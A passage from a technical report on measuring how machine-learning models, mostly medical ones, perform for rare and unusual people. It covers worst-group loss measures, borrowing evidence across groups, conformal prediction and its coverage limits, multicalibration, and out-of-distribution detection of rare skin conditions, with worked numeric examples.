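The correlation was 0.86 across all the chest X-rays but −0.60 on the selected 55,000. It stayed positive in random subsets and was close to zero on the cases that models most often got wrong, so the method had not simply selected difficult or mislabelled cases.

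MIT EECS's *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics* quotes one of the researchers as saying that the best model on average could be the worst for 6–75% of the new data. This overstates the paper's finding of a negative correlation, which means that models that did better on average tended to do worse on these cases. The top model need not have come last or done badly, and every model still beat chance on the tumour slides.

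The loss may also be small. Suppose model A is correct on 80% of the selected X-rays and 50% of the rest, while model B is correct on 78% and 80%. Model B is worse on 77% of the cases, but only by two percentage points. Overall, it is correct on about 78.5% of the X-rays, compared with 73.1% for model A, and most hospitals would reasonably choose it.

OODSelect is good evidence that a single average can hide a reversal, but it is a poor tool for finding people in the extreme tail. Its subsets are large, and it needs hundreds of models. It also selects test cases without giving a rule that a doctor could use to decide whether a new patient belongs with them. For example, a lung-lining abnormality was only slightly more common in the chest X-ray subset (68%) than in the full set (61%). The reversal did not appear in vision-language models, which learn from images and text together, but these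 models may have been trained on the test images.

### Average loss over the worst-served people

Another measure avoids naming groups altogether. The tester chooses a fraction of people, α, and calculates the average loss among the α whom the model serves worst. Li, Namkoong and Xia (2024), in *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations*, write it in a form equivalent to this:

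W_α = min over η of { η + E[max(μ(Z) − η, 0)] / α }

Z stands for the traits the tester considers, and μ(Z) is the expected loss for people with those traits. The best value of η is the loss that separates the worst-served fraction from everyone else.

For example, a model might have an error rate of 5% for 90% of people, 20% for another 8% and 60% for the last 2%. Its average error rate is 7.3%, but among the worst-served 10% of people it is (0.08 × 20% + 0.02 × 60%) / 0.1, or 28%. The tester can also set a limit on the error rate and find how large a group must be to guarantee that the model stays within it. If the limit is 30%, the model meets it for any group defined by these traits that makes up at least 8% of the population.

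The measure has to rank people by expected loss. If it ranked them by actual results, the worst-served 5% in this example would always be people the model got wrong, so their error rate would be 100%. But nobody can observe expected loss, so the tester has to train a second model to predict it from people's traits, and that model has the same trouble with people with rare traits as the first one.

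The paper's limits on the error of the estimate grow in proportion to 1/α, where α is the fraction of people counted as worst-served, so they are a thousand times wider for the worst-served ten-thousandth than for the worst-served tenth. In an example on doses of warfarin, a blood thinner, the paper uses an α of 5%. A good result at that level is weak evidence about a much smaller group. If the model failed every person with a 1-in-10,000 trait, they would add only 0.2 percentage points to the error rate of the worst-served 5%.

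### Two measures for rare cases

In *The Average Patient Fallacy*, Azhir and colleagues propose two measures that hospitals could monitor. The rare-case performance gap is the model's performance on common cases minus its performance on rare ones:

RCPG = P_common − P_rare

P can be any performance measure, such as sensitivity or AUC. If a model is 95% accurate on common cases and correct on 18 of 20 rare ones, the gap is five percentage points. Almost all the uncertainty comes from the 20 rare cases, and the confidence interval for the gap runs from about −2 to 25 points, so the model might do slightly better on rare cases or much worse. A small gap also doesn't prove that a model is good, because a model that does badly on everyone has a small gap too.

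The rare-case calibration error measures calibration on rare cases alone:

RCCE = E[ | P(correct | rare, confidence) − confidence | ]

To estimate calibration error, testers usually group cases by the model's confidence and compare confidence with accuracy at each level. Twenty rare cases spread evenly over ten levels leave two at each. At a confidence of 90%, a perfectly calibrated model will get both right 81% of the time, one right 18% of the time and neither right 1% of the time. The measured accuracy is then 100%, 50% or 0%, which is off by 10, 40 or 90 points. On average, the model appears to have a calibration error of 16 points at that level, even though its true error is zero. With 200 cases at each level, the average would be less than two points.

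Chance therefore raises this measure, most of all for the smallest groups. For this reason, Sutariya and Petersen warn against using ordinary calibration error to compare groups of different sizes, and their toolbox includes a version that corrects for this bias. The formula also leaves out the direction of the error, so an underconfident model can score as badly as an overconfident one, although Azhir and colleagues interpret a high error as overconfidence.

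Both measures also need a definition of "rare". Azhir and colleagues suggest dividing a condition's clinical importance score by its prevalence and monitoring the condition if the result is above a threshold. This helps a hospital decide which conditions to watch but doesn't make the measurements less noisy.

### Recruiting more members of a small group

The most reliable remedy is to test more people from the group. *Heterogeneity and Subgrouping in Modern Statistics and AI* (2026) warns that random evaluation rarely detects harm to small groups and advises auditors to target rare cases. An auditor sampling at random would need about three million people to find 300 with a 1-in-10,000 trait, but a patient registry might supply those 300 directly.

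Sutariya and Petersen built a test set from a large chest X-ray collection. They aimed for 35 examples of each of 11 findings in each of five racial groups, and used all the available examples when there were fewer than 35. The test set had only 1,757 images but still covered every group.

A deliberately unbalanced test set gives the wrong overall average unless testers weight each group's result by its share of the population. Suppose a model is 95% accurate on 1,000 ordinary people and 70% accurate on 300 rare ones. The raw average is 89%, but if the rare people make up one in 10,000 of the population, the true average is almost exactly 95%.

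Correcting for how people entered the sample is harder. Registry patients, like the athletes already known to be ill, may have more obvious disease than undiagnosed people. And researchers cannot recruit 300 unrelated patients with a disease known in only forty families.

### Borrowing evidence from similar groups

When no more people are available, statisticians can combine a small group's result with results from related groups. In the simplest version,

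pooled estimate = w × group's own result + (1 − w) × overall result, where w = τ² / (τ² + σ²/n)

Here τ is how much true performance typically varies between groups, σ² is the variance of a single result and n is the group's size. If accuracy typically varies by five points between groups and the overall accuracy is 90%, a group of 20 people has a weight of about 0.36. A measured accuracy of 70% then becomes a pooled estimate of 83%. With 2,000 people, the weight is 0.98 and the estimate stays close to 70%.

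*SureMap* (Khodak, Mackey and colleagues, 2024) extends this to groups that share some traits. The method treats a group's error rate as the sum of an overall effect, an effect for each trait and an effect for their combination. It estimates from the data how much weight to give each kind of effect. An estimate for older women can therefore draw on results for older men and younger women. Organisations that use the same model can also share their group averages without sharing anyone's records. In a test on census data from 50 US states and territories, this roughly halved the typical error of the estimates.

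Pooling is risky for the people this report is about, because it assumes that a small group is probably much like the others. If the model really is only 70% accurate for the group of 20, the estimate of 83% understates the 20-point gap by 13 points. Khodak and colleagues warn that their method makes disparities look smaller and could lead to overly optimistic conclusions. They also left groups with fewer than 40 people out of their evaluation, so it doesn't show how well the method works for the smallest groups.

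Khodak and colleagues advise looking at confidence intervals as well as estimates, but pooling can make the intervals too narrow. *Small Area Bayesian Dynamic Borrowing* (2026) simulated school test results for small groups of pupils. With a standard pooling method, intervals meant to contain the true value 95% of the time did so 72% of the time when groups were similar and 50% when they differed. A method that borrows more cautiously from other groups reached 93% in both situations but was somewhat less precise.

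*Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation* (Kawano, Li and Parker, 2026) offers a way to choose between pooled and separate estimates by scoring both on the test data. This can prevent a bad choice overall, but the method that is more accurate across most groups may still be wrong for an unusual one.

### Simulated and altered cases

When testers can't find enough real cases, they can also create them, for example by changing a single fact in an ordinary record and checking whether the model's output changes as it should. If a tester raises the stated age from 60 to 100 in 500 records, each altered record can be compared with its original, so differences between patients don't obscure the effect of the change. This test can show that a model ignores age, but it can't measure the model's accuracy for centenarians, because a real 100-year-old would also have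 different blood test results and a different medical history.

A fully simulated case has a related limit, because it contains only what its designer knows about the group. A high score on simulated patients with a rare disease may just mean that the model and the designer learned from the same textbook.

Simulation is more dependable for checking the test methods themselves, because the designer knows the right answer. Bissoto and colleagues tried their slice search on artificial data with known groups before using it on real X-rays. In the critical-care study, simulations showed that the statistical results were less reliable for very small groups.

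### Groups that nobody has named

Group reporting, worst-group accuracy and recruitment all require someone to think of the group first. *Algorithmic Fairness Beyond Legally Protected Groups and When Group Labels Are Unknown* (Mahamadou, Gichoya and Trotsyuk, 2025) reviewed 73 studies of fairness in healthcare AI. Of these, 90% defined groups by demographic traits, mostly sex and race, and 14% by clinical traits. None checked results for disabled people.

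A model can pass every demographic check and still fail a group defined by something else. Mahamadou and colleagues cite a breast cancer screening system that performed evenly across race, ethnicity and age but did worse on certain kinds of image and tumour.

They also interviewed patients, clinicians and developers about three tools at Stanford's hospitals, asking who might be at particular risk. The interviews produced a list of 11 groups. One doctor worried about dialysis patients, whose laboratory results fluctuate, and a developer of a tool for detecting hypertrophic cardiomyopathy worried about young Black athletes. Earlier research on athletes' heart traces supports the developer's concern. The interviews did not measure whether the tools failed any of these groups, but asking people who know the patients is an easy way to decide what to measure.

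Automatic searches can find groups that nobody has named, and can reveal a problem with an X-ray machine that no doctor has noticed. But they mainly find larger groups. Interviews complement them because they can identify a group with only two members in the test set.

### People who belong to no group

Performance is harder to measure for someone with a unique combination of traits, because an error rate describes a set of cases and one case gives only a single right or wrong result. Pooling results from people who share some of the traits can provide an estimate, but only if we assume that the combination itself has little effect on the error rate. That assumption may be false for a person with two rare diseases that affect each other.

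Testers could pool unusual people into one group, whatever makes them unusual. In a test set of 100,000 people, the 1% furthest from the average would number 1,000, enough to measure accuracy to within about two percentage points. Low accuracy would be a clear warning, but a high score would be only mildly reassuring, because these people have little in common and the model could still fail any one of them.

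Selecting cases by their distance from the average can also miss the ones that matter. When Salaudeen and colleagues selected the images furthest from the familiar data, they did not find the reversals that OODSelect found.

Simulation can help once someone has noticed how a person differs. After hearing about the woman who pushes her wheelchair backwards, a developer could generate thousands of scenes of wheelchairs moving that way, on different streets and in different weather, and measure how often a driving model stops. The result would apply to the simulated scenes and not directly to her, but would be far more informative than a test on one recording.

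## Uncertainty estimates for people unlike the training data

A model's wrong prediction about someone does less harm if the model also reports high uncertainty, because a doctor can then order another test. For people in the tail, this safeguard works only if the reported uncertainty rises when the model has little data about people like them. Standard models don't guarantee this, and there are mathematical limits on what any method can guarantee for one person.

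### Noise and lack of data

A prediction can be uncertain because outcomes vary even among similar people, or because the model has too few similar people to learn from. Statisticians call these aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty; plainer names are noise and lack of data. Suppose a drug lowers blood pressure by an amount that varies between similar patients with a standard deviation s of 5 mmHg. A model that estimates the average drop from n such patients has

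variance of the prediction error = s² + s²/n

The expected squared error of a prediction is s² + s²/n, where n is the number of similar patients in the training data. The s² term is noise, and the s²/n term comes from lack of data. With 100 similar patients, the typical error is 5.02 mmHg, barely more than the 5 mmHg from noise alone. With one similar patient, it is 7.1 mmHg. With none, the formula is undefined, and the model has to extrapolate from people who are different.

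When a person is unlike anyone in the training data, a model should report more uncertainty due to lack of data. The uncertainty due to random variation in outcomes need not be any greater, since a 105-year-old's response to a drug may be as consistent as anyone else's. A single probability doesn't distinguish between these two kinds of uncertainty. A stated risk of 50% could mean that half of 10,000 similar patients fell ill, or that the model had no data on similar patients. More records would help only in the second case.

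Neither measure protects someone whose only rare trait is not recorded, because the training data contains many records that look like theirs.

### Why a network can grow more confident far from its data

Many neural networks are built from rectified linear units (ReLUs), which pass on positive numbers and turn negative ones into zero. Such a network divides all possible inputs into a finite number of regions, and within each region the score it gives each answer changes at a constant rate. An input that moves away from the training data in a straight line eventually enters a region that goes on forever. One answer's score usually rises faster than the others there, so its lead keeps growing with distance.

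With two possible answers, the network converts the lead into a confidence:

confidence = 1 / (1 + e^(−lead))

If a network's score for one of two classes leads the other by half a point for every standard deviation a person is from the average, its confidence is 73% for someone two standard deviations out, 99.3% at ten and 99.995% at twenty, where it has no training data.

*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proved that a ReLU network's confidence approaches 100% as an input moves away from the training data in almost any direction. The proof requires that no two answers' scores change in exactly the same way within a region, which is nearly always true of a trained network. A common correction for overconfidence divides every score by a fixed number, but confidence still approaches 100% farther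 out. In the example, dividing by two halves the lead, so confidence reaches 99.3% at twenty standard deviations instead of ten. Rejecting low-confidence answers doesn't help either, because confidence is high this far from the training data.

The theorem is about inputs arbitrarily far from the training data, but people's ages and blood pressures have biological limits. Hein and colleagues note that the result does not directly apply to images, because pixel values are also bounded. It also doesn't cover someone whose measurements are each ordinary but rare in combination. Many newer networks, including those behind chatbots, rescale their internal values in ways that the proof does not allow for. The result shows that nothing in the design of a ReLU network makes confidence fall for an outlier, but a doctor can't use it to work out how overconfident a particular model is about a woman of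 108.

An older design, the radial basis function network, handles unfamiliar inputs better. Its scores depend on the distance to each training example and fade to zero far from all of them, so if there are three possible answers, each gets a third of the probability. Hein and colleagues also trained ordinary networks to give low-confidence predictions on images of random noise. This lowered their confidence on noise and on unrelated photographs, with little loss of accuracy on the original task. A rare patient's record looks much more like the training data than noise does, so the training may not lower confidence on such records.

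### Ensembles and distance-aware models

An ensemble is a group of models trained on the same task from different random starting points. Their predictions should agree where data are plentiful but can differ where data are scarce. Suppose five models estimate a patient's risk at 95%, 90%, 60%, 20% and 5%. The average is 54%, but the spread suggests a lack of data. If all five estimates were 54%, the uncertainty would more likely come from noise.

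Agreement among the models in an ensemble is weaker evidence that they are right than it seems, because they share their training data. Five driving models trained on people whose wheelchairs move forwards could all be confidently wrong about a woman who travels backwards in hers. *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (Mehrtens, Bucher and Brinker, 2025) cites two comparisons in which ensembles and similar methods did not consistently estimate uncertainty better than a single network's confidence.

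Bayesian neural networks extend the idea by considering many possible settings of a network's numbers and giving more weight to those that fit the training data. Slavutsky and Blei (2025) point out in *Quantifying Uncertainty in the Presence of Distribution Shifts* that this weighting stays the same no matter how unusual a new patient is. The uncertainty of a prediction can still depend on the patient. In a simple linear model, a small doubt about the slope becomes a large doubt about the prediction as the patient gets further from the data. Their conclusion that a new patient does not affect the uncertainty is therefore too strong, although a complex network's uncertainty is not guaranteed to grow in this way.

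Distance-aware models raise their uncertainty as a new case gets further from the training examples, usually measuring distance after a network has converted each case into a list of learned features. Slavutsky and Blei show that distance can mislead, using an example that is easy to adapt to medicine. Suppose patients are at high risk if a blood value is above 50. A model trained on values from 40 to 60 has learned where the boundary is and can easily classify a patient at 90, even though that patient is far from the training data. But a model trained only on values below 20 and above 80 could be badly wrong about a patient at 50, who may be right at the average of its training data.

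Slavutsky and Blei's method lets the model's weights depend on the new patient. If nearly everyone in the training data is 40, a model can't separate the effect of age from the general level of risk, so it should be less certain about a 90-year-old. The method trains the model on many small random samples of the original data to prepare it for unfamiliar patients. It gave better uncertainty estimates than existing methods on simulated and real data. But resampling only changes how common each kind of patient is, so it can't add kinds that are missing from the data.

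### Conformal prediction on nine patients

All these methods are attempts to make uncertainty behave sensibly, and none guarantees how often the model will be right. Conformal prediction does. It turns any model's output into a range, or a set of possible answers, with a guaranteed average coverage. (Coverage is how often the range or set contains the truth.) Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019), in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, describe the most common version, which works as follows for the blood pressure drug:

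1. Fit a model to one set of patients.
2. Run it on other patients whose outcomes are known, called the calibration set, and record the size of each error. Suppose nine patients have errors of 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 8, 9 and 12 mmHg.
3. Choose the share of misses to allow, α, and take the k-th smallest error, where k is (1 − α)(n + 1), rounded up, and n is the number of calibration patients. For 90% coverage, k is 0.9 × 10 = 9, so the answer is the largest error, 12.
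4. Add and subtract that error from the prediction for a new patient. If the model predicts a drop of 15 mmHg, the range is 3 to 27.

If the new patient comes from the same population as the other nine, the model's error for that patient is equally likely to take any of the ten places in the ranking. It has one chance in ten of being the largest, so the range contains the true drop at least 90% of the time. This holds however accurate the model is and however its errors are distributed, though a bad model's larger errors make the ranges wider. For a diagnosis, the method returns a set of diseases instead of a range.

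The coverage guarantee depends on new patients resembling the calibration patients as a group. Mehrtens and colleagues trained models to find tumours in tissue images from three clinics. Coverage held on new images from those clinics, but it did not hold on images from two other clinics or when the share of images with tumours changed. Recalibrating with 1,000 images from the new clinics restored coverage there.

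### What an average guarantee leaves open

Prediction ranges that contain the true value for 90% of patients overall can miss it for every member of a small group. If the group makes up 1% of patients, the ranges need to be right for only 90.9% of everyone else to average 90%. For a trait that affects one person in 10,000, they need to be right for 90.009% of everyone else, a difference too small to notice. Barber and colleagues give the example of a doctor whose ranges are right for 95% of patients but never for those under 25.

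The procedure above makes such failures more likely, because it gives everyone a range of the same width. If the model is usually wrong by 30 mmHg about patients with a rare kidney disease, a range of 12 mmHg on either side of its prediction will miss the true value for most of them.

Average coverage limits how many people can have poor coverage. *PAC-style Bounds on the Conditional Validity of Conformal Predictors* (Colombo, 2026) shows that with a coverage target of 1 − α, at least a share 1 − δ of people have coverage of at least 1 − α/δ. With a 90% target, at least half of people have coverage of 80% or more, and at least four-fifths have coverage of 50% or more. At δ = 0.1 the lower bound falls to zero, so it guarantees no coverage for the worst-served tenth.

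A sharper version uses the variance of coverage between people, which Colombo estimated at 0.007 to 0.015 on four datasets with a 95% target. If the variance is 0.01, then, ignoring sampling error, at least 90% of people have coverage of 65% or more. This still guarantees no coverage for the worst-served 1%. The estimates also rely on each person's nearest neighbours in the data, who may not be very similar to them if the person is an outlier.

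### Why no method can promise coverage to each individual

A patient would prefer a range that contains the true outcome for 90% of people with exactly their own record. Vovk (*Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors*, 2012) and Lei and Wasserman (*Distribution Free Prediction Bands*, 2012) proved that no useful method can guarantee this from a finite amount of data without assumptions about how outcomes depend on the record. Their results apply when the chance of an exact repeat of a record is zero, as when records include continuous measurements.

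Vovk showed that a method with this guarantee would give an infinitely long range at least 90% of the time for almost every such record. For diagnoses, it would have to include each possible disease at least 90% of the time, so with ten candidates its sets would contain at least nine on average. Lei and Wasserman showed that the length of the ranges has no upper limit in any neighbourhood of such a record, however small.

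Finite data can't rule out a sudden change in outcomes at one exact set of characteristics. Patients with blood values of 6.1 and 6.3 may all respond well to a drug, but without assumptions, the data can't exclude a completely different response at 6.2174. They would almost certainly look the same whether or not the response changed there. A method whose guarantee must hold in both cases must therefore allow for any outcome in both.

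The proofs leave researchers two options. If a model uses only sex and age in whole years, thousands of patients have identical records, and researchers can calibrate on those patients alone. They can also assume that similar patients have similar outcomes. Under assumptions of this kind, Lei and Wasserman's method approaches the right coverage for individuals as the data grow. For someone in the extreme tail, the estimate depends mostly on this assumption, and there are few similar patients to test it on.

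Barber and colleagues set a weaker target: 90% coverage in every possible group that makes up at least a share δ of the population, without naming the groups. A crude way to achieve this is to run ordinary conformal prediction with a miss rate of αδ instead of α, where α is 10%. Even if every miss fell on one group of share δ, that group's miss rate would be αδ/δ, or α. For groups as small as 1% of the population, this requires 99.9% coverage overall.

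They proved that no method can do much better than the crude one when records contain continuous measurements. With a 90% target, the ranges must on average be at least nine-tenths as wide as the narrowest ones that would cover 99.9% of everyone. If errors follow a bell curve, 99.9% ranges are twice as wide as 90% ranges. To protect every group that makes up one in 10,000 people, the crude method needs 99.999% coverage, which requires at least 99,999 calibration patients and makes the ranges 2.7 times as wide as 90% ranges. Errors with longer tails would make the ranges even wider.

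### Groups named in advance

The result still allows guarantees for a short list of groups named in advance. The simplest method, which Vovk describes, calibrates each group separately by ranking a new patient's error only against errors from the same group. The range is finite only if the group has at least (1 − α)/α calibration cases.

| Target coverage | Calibration cases needed in the group | Random sample expected to contain that many people with a 1-in-10,000 trait |
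|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4 | 40,000 |
| 90% | 9 | 90,000 |
| 95% | 19 | 190,000 |
| 99% | 99 | 990,000 |

These minimums are small enough to be practical for many rare diseases, but they are risky. The 90% is an average over all the sets of nine patients a hospital might have used, and a real hospital uses only one set. If that set happens to contain only patients whose prediction errors are small, the ranges for later patients will be too narrow. With nine patients, there is a 13% chance (0.8⁹) that the true coverage is below 80%. With 99 patients and the same 90% target, that chance is under 1%.

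The calibration cases must also be ones the model did not train on. If a hospital has 18 patients with a rare disease and uses nine for calibration, the model can learn from only the other nine. Mehrtens and colleagues note a debate about whether such extra data would be better used to improve the model.

Separate calibration also breaks down when groups overlap. A woman of 95 with kidney disease belongs to several groups, and the hospital may not have nine patients who share all her traits. Gibbs, Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Conformal Prediction with Conditional Guarantees*, start from the fact that coverage is right for every individual only if

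E[ f(X) × (covered − (1 − α)) ] = 0

for every possible function f of a person's record X, where "covered" is 1 if the range contains the truth and 0 if it doesn't. Their method requires this only for a chosen collection of functions. A single constant function gives the ordinary average guarantee. A function for each group, equal to 1 for members and 0 for everyone else, guarantees coverage in every group on the list, including overlapping ones. Other functions can represent expected changes in the mix of patients, such as an ageing population.

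One version of the method gives exactly the target coverage by adding some randomness to the ranges. The version without randomness gives each group at least the target and at most

1 − α + (number of groups) / ((n + 1) × group's share of the population)

With 20 groups and 10,000 calibration patients, the ranges contain the true value for between 90% and 92% of a group that makes up a tenth of the population. For a group that makes up 1%, the upper limit is 110%, which has no effect because a share can't exceed 100%. The smaller group is still guaranteed at least 90%, but its ranges may be far wider than its members need.

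Experiments also suggest that such methods need more than the minimum number of cases. *Kandinsky Conformal Prediction* (2025) presents a method for overlapping groups and tests it on online comments that mention gender, religion and other traits. The method came closest to the target across groups when the calibration set averaged more than 500 comments per group. With 250 per group, a simpler method that calibrated each type of comment separately did better.

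### Multicalibration

Multicalibration applies the same idea to stated risks instead of ranges. It requires a model to be well calibrated within each of a long list of overlapping groups.

In the earlier example, 100 people had a stated risk of 20%, but ten of them had a rare trait and a much higher true risk. That model is well calibrated overall but not multicalibrated for a list of groups that includes people with the trait. To fix this, a computer searches for a group and a risk level at which stated and actual risks differ by more than a set tolerance, adjusts the predictions there, and repeats the search until it finds no such gap. Here, the stated risks would move to 80% for people with the trait and about 13% for the others.

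Multi-accuracy is a weaker requirement, under which stated risks need only match actual risks on average within each group. Gibbs and colleagues note that their condition has the same form.

Meeting either requirement takes data from every group on the list. Measuring an actual risk of about 20% to within five percentage points takes roughly 250 people, and multicalibration requires this at each level of stated risk. With ten levels, that is about 2,500 people per group. In a group of 20, an apparent gap between stated and actual risk may be due to chance, and correcting it could make the predictions worse.

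### Coverage by diagnosis and by patient group

In medical imaging, a coverage guarantee that holds on average can fail for particular conditions. Mehrtens and colleagues calibrated models on 500 images of seven skin conditions. Overall coverage met the target, but it was too high for ordinary moles and too low for the other six conditions, including melanoma.

In *Adaptive Conformal Redistribution for Inter-class Transitional Uncertainty in Medical Image Classification*, Ghosh, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2026) found a larger gap in photographs of the mouth. Their target was 80%. The collection had only 129 images of oral cancer, so they also trained a version of the model with 750 AI-generated cancer images added.

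| Diagnosis | Coverage with real training images only | Coverage with generated cancer images added |
|---|---|---|
| All | 84.0% | 82.3% |
| Benign | 83.8% | 67.2% |
| Possibly precancerous | 87.8% | 91.9% |
| Cancer | 44.1% | 76.2% |

The 44.1% is 15 of 34 cancers, with a 95% interval of about 29% to 61%, so chance alone does not explain the shortfall. The generated images seem to have helped, but the second test used 84 cancers, 50 of which the researchers had moved from the training data, so the two results are not strictly comparable. Coverage of benign cases also fell by 17 percentage points. The guarantee applies only to average coverage, so coverage can rise for one diagnosis while falling for another.

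Calibrating each diagnosis separately would address the problem more directly. An 80% target needs only four calibration cases, and the collection had enough cancer images.

When Ghosh and colleagues grouped the same patients by age, sex, smoking and betel chewing, coverage was fairly stable across groups, but the average number of diagnoses in a set differed. They attribute the stability to conformal prediction's "distribution-free behavior". But the method doesn't guarantee coverage within each group, as the cancer result shows, so a better explanation is that these groups were about equally hard to diagnose. The group figures also have no margins of error.

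*Stochastic Grouping Conformal Prediction for Effective Subgroup Reliability* (Zhong, Tai and colleagues, October 2026) describes a method meant to even out coverage across groups without using group labels. A model learns several typical patterns of error and represents each patient as a mixture of them. The method then compares each patient's error with what is normal for that mixture, since an error of 12 might be extreme for one patient and ordinary for another. Finally, it applies standard conformal prediction to these adjusted errors, which preserves the guarantee on average coverage.

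The table shows the average distance between a group's coverage and the 90% target, in percentage points. Coverage above the target counts as a gap too.

| Method | Simulated heart patients | Nursery school applications | Boston hospital records (MIMIC-IV) | Breast tissue images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard conformal prediction | 14.5 | 20.4 | 27.1 | 15.7 |
| Protecting every combination of traits | 6.0 | 15.5 | 19.7 | 11.6 |
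| FaReG, a method that searches for badly covered groups | 4.7 | 13.3 | 0.5 | 7.4 |
| Stochastic grouping | 4.2 | 11.8 | 0.8 | 6.2 |

Standard conformal prediction covered at least one group in the hospital records less than 63% of the time. This follows from the average gap of 27.1 points, because a group's coverage can exceed the 90% target by at most ten points. But that baseline may have been unusually weak. Its overall coverage had a standard deviation of 10.6 points between runs, whereas a calibration set of 1,000 patients should give about one point.

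Stochastic grouping did well without making its sets larger, but the test provides little evidence about the extreme tail. The hospital groups came from three traits with two values each (race, gender and insurance status), so there were few groups. Zhong and colleagues prove that a group's coverage falls short of the target by no more than the mismatch between the adjusted errors of its members and those of everyone else. Nobody can measure that mismatch for a group with almost no data. The method may work for a rare patient whose errors follow a pattern common in other patients, but it cannot learn a pattern unique to one patient.

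### Whether a wide range helps the patient

An accurate range is useful if it changes or confirms what a doctor should do. A predicted drop in blood pressure of 3 to 27 mmHg is imprecise, but every value in the range is an improvement. A range from a rise of 10 to a drop of 40 would be a reason to start with a low dose and measure again. Either range would help the patient more than a single predicted drop of 15 with no warning about uncertainty. Similarly, if the laboratory reported a range of 55 to 115 for the muscular man whose kidney function estimate is 66, his doctor would have an obvious reason to order the cystatin C test.

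Sets of diagnoses can be harder to use. Mehrtens and colleagues point out that a test with two possible answers could reach 90% coverage by giving 80% of patients only the right answer, 10% only the wrong one and 10% both. It could also reach 90% by giving 90% of patients both answers and the rest only the wrong one. When they sorted the seven skin conditions into benign and malignant, most sets at high coverage contained some of each, and they call such sets uninformative.

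That judgement is right for a screening programme, which has to decide whom to examine first. For one patient, a set that contains both mole and melanoma can justify a biopsy, especially if the model would otherwise have reported only a mole. But the set does not give the probability of melanoma, which a doctor needs to weigh the benefits of a biopsy against its harms.

A model can also be less useful to one group even when its coverage is the same for everyone. If it gives most patients one possible diagnosis and patients with a rare condition five, its coverage could be 90% for both groups, but the second group still needs further tests to find out which diagnosis is right. Comparisons between groups should therefore include the size of the prediction sets as well as their coverage.

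For the smallest groups, a hospital may have to accept a lower coverage guarantee. With n calibration cases, the highest coverage it can guarantee with a finite range is n/(n + 1), which is 83% for five patients and 50% for one. An 83% range may still be narrow enough to guide treatment. An infinite range is also valid, but it gives the doctor no useful information about the patient.

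## Detecting a case outside a model's scope and handing it over

If a model can't give a useful answer about someone, a doctor or another qualified person may be able to. Handing the case over helps only if the system picks out the right cases and whoever receives them does better than the model would have.

### How detectors score a case

Out-of-distribution detection methods are designed to flag inputs unlike the training data. Each method scores an input and flags it if the score passes a cut-off.

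The simplest detectors use the model's own confidence. For example, a detector accepts a skin model's most likely diagnosis if the model gives it a probability of 95%, but flags the case if that probability is only 30%. This method can fail badly for extreme inputs, because some networks become more confident far from their training data.

Other detectors, like distance-aware models, compare a new case's learned features with those of the training cases, often using the squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest diagnosis:

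D² = min over c of (z − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ_c)

Here z stands for the new case's features, μ_c for the average features of diagnosis c, and Σ for how the features vary together.

Density models flag cases where the probability density, p(x), is low.

All three flag an obviously foreign input, such as a photograph of a car sent to a skin model, more easily than a near miss, such as a rare skin disease in an ordinary photograph. Inputs from people in the tail are usually near misses. The photograph of the rare disease has the same lighting, background and camera as thousands of training images, and only a small patch of skin is different.

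### Rare skin conditions in ordinary photographs

In *Does Your Dermatology Classifier Know What It Doesn't Know?*, Roy, Ren and colleagues (2021) tested detectors on near misses of this kind. Their 14,427 cases came from clinics in California and Hawaii and covered 26 common conditions, with at least 100 cases each, and 199 rarer ones, some with a single case. The rarer conditions made up about a fifth of the cases.

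The researchers trained their models on the common conditions and 68 of the rare ones, and tested whether the models could flag 65 rare conditions absent from training. Their method gives each known rare condition its own class and adds a training penalty for confusing common conditions with rare ones. A case's score is the total probability of all the rare classes. If 30 of these classes each get a probability of 2%, the total is 60%, a strong sign of something rare even though no single rare condition is likely.

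| Method | AUC for telling rare from common |
|---|---|
| Distance between features | 0.681 |
| Model's confidence | 0.721 |
| One extra class for all known rare conditions | 0.756 |
| A class for each known rare condition, plus the penalty | 0.794 |
| Five varied models combined | 0.830 |

An AUC of 0.83 is far better than guessing but too low for a detector to work without human supervision. At a cut-off that classified 95% of one type of case correctly, the combined models misclassified 61.4% of the other type. Detection improved steadily as the researchers added known rare conditions to the training data, with no sign of levelling off.

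In a summary of the work, Roy and Ren (2022), in *Does Your Medical Image Classifier Know What It Doesn't Know?*, describe penalties for different mistakes. A wrong diagnosis costs 1 point, declining to diagnose a common condition costs 0.5, and declining to diagnose a rare one costs nothing. If q is the chance that a case is rare and the model is right about 76.3% of common cases, as the combined models were, declining is the better choice when

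0.5(1 − q) < q + 0.237(1 − q)

which is true when q is above about 21%. Since about a fifth of all patients had a rare condition, the average patient is almost at that threshold before anyone examines a photograph. The result depends heavily on the zero penalty, which assumes that somebody else will then diagnose the rare condition.

### Whether detectors answer the wrong question

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that better scores won't solve the problem. A model trained to tell cats from dogs doesn't have to learn what distinguishes either from an aeroplane. If an aeroplane shares the features that separate cats from dogs, the model can classify it as one or the other with high confidence.

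Each kind of detector measures something only partly related to whether a case is outside the model's scope. Confidence measures how clearly the model can choose among the answers it has, so it can be low for an ordinary but ambiguous case and high for one outside the model's scope. Distance measures how unusual a case's features are, but those features may leave out whatever makes the case different. Li and colleagues trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then tested whether a distance method could flag dogs. The AUC was 0.537, barely better than guessing, because dogs and cats had very similar features.

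A density detector also ignores how common a value is among foreign cases. Suppose familiar cases follow a bell curve centred on 0 and foreign cases follow one centred on 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. Values of 2 and −2 are equally rare among familiar cases, so the detector gives them the same score. But a value of 2 is about seven times as common among foreign cases as among familiar ones, while a value of −2 is about 400 times as common among familiar cases as among foreign ones. A detector can use this difference only if it has information about the foreign cases.

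Li and colleagues also tested the main proposed fixes:

- Larger models trained on more data learn more useful features, but improvement on near misses was very slow.
- Methods based on lack of data, such as ensembles, can get worse as familiar data accumulate, because the models become surer of their answers everywhere.
- Training a model to be uncertain about foreign images lowered its accuracy by more than ten percentage points on familiar objects in altered images.
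- An extra class for "anything else" works only if its training examples resemble the foreign cases that turn up later. A model trained on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as foreign examples, recognised bottles as foreign but had trouble with hamsters.

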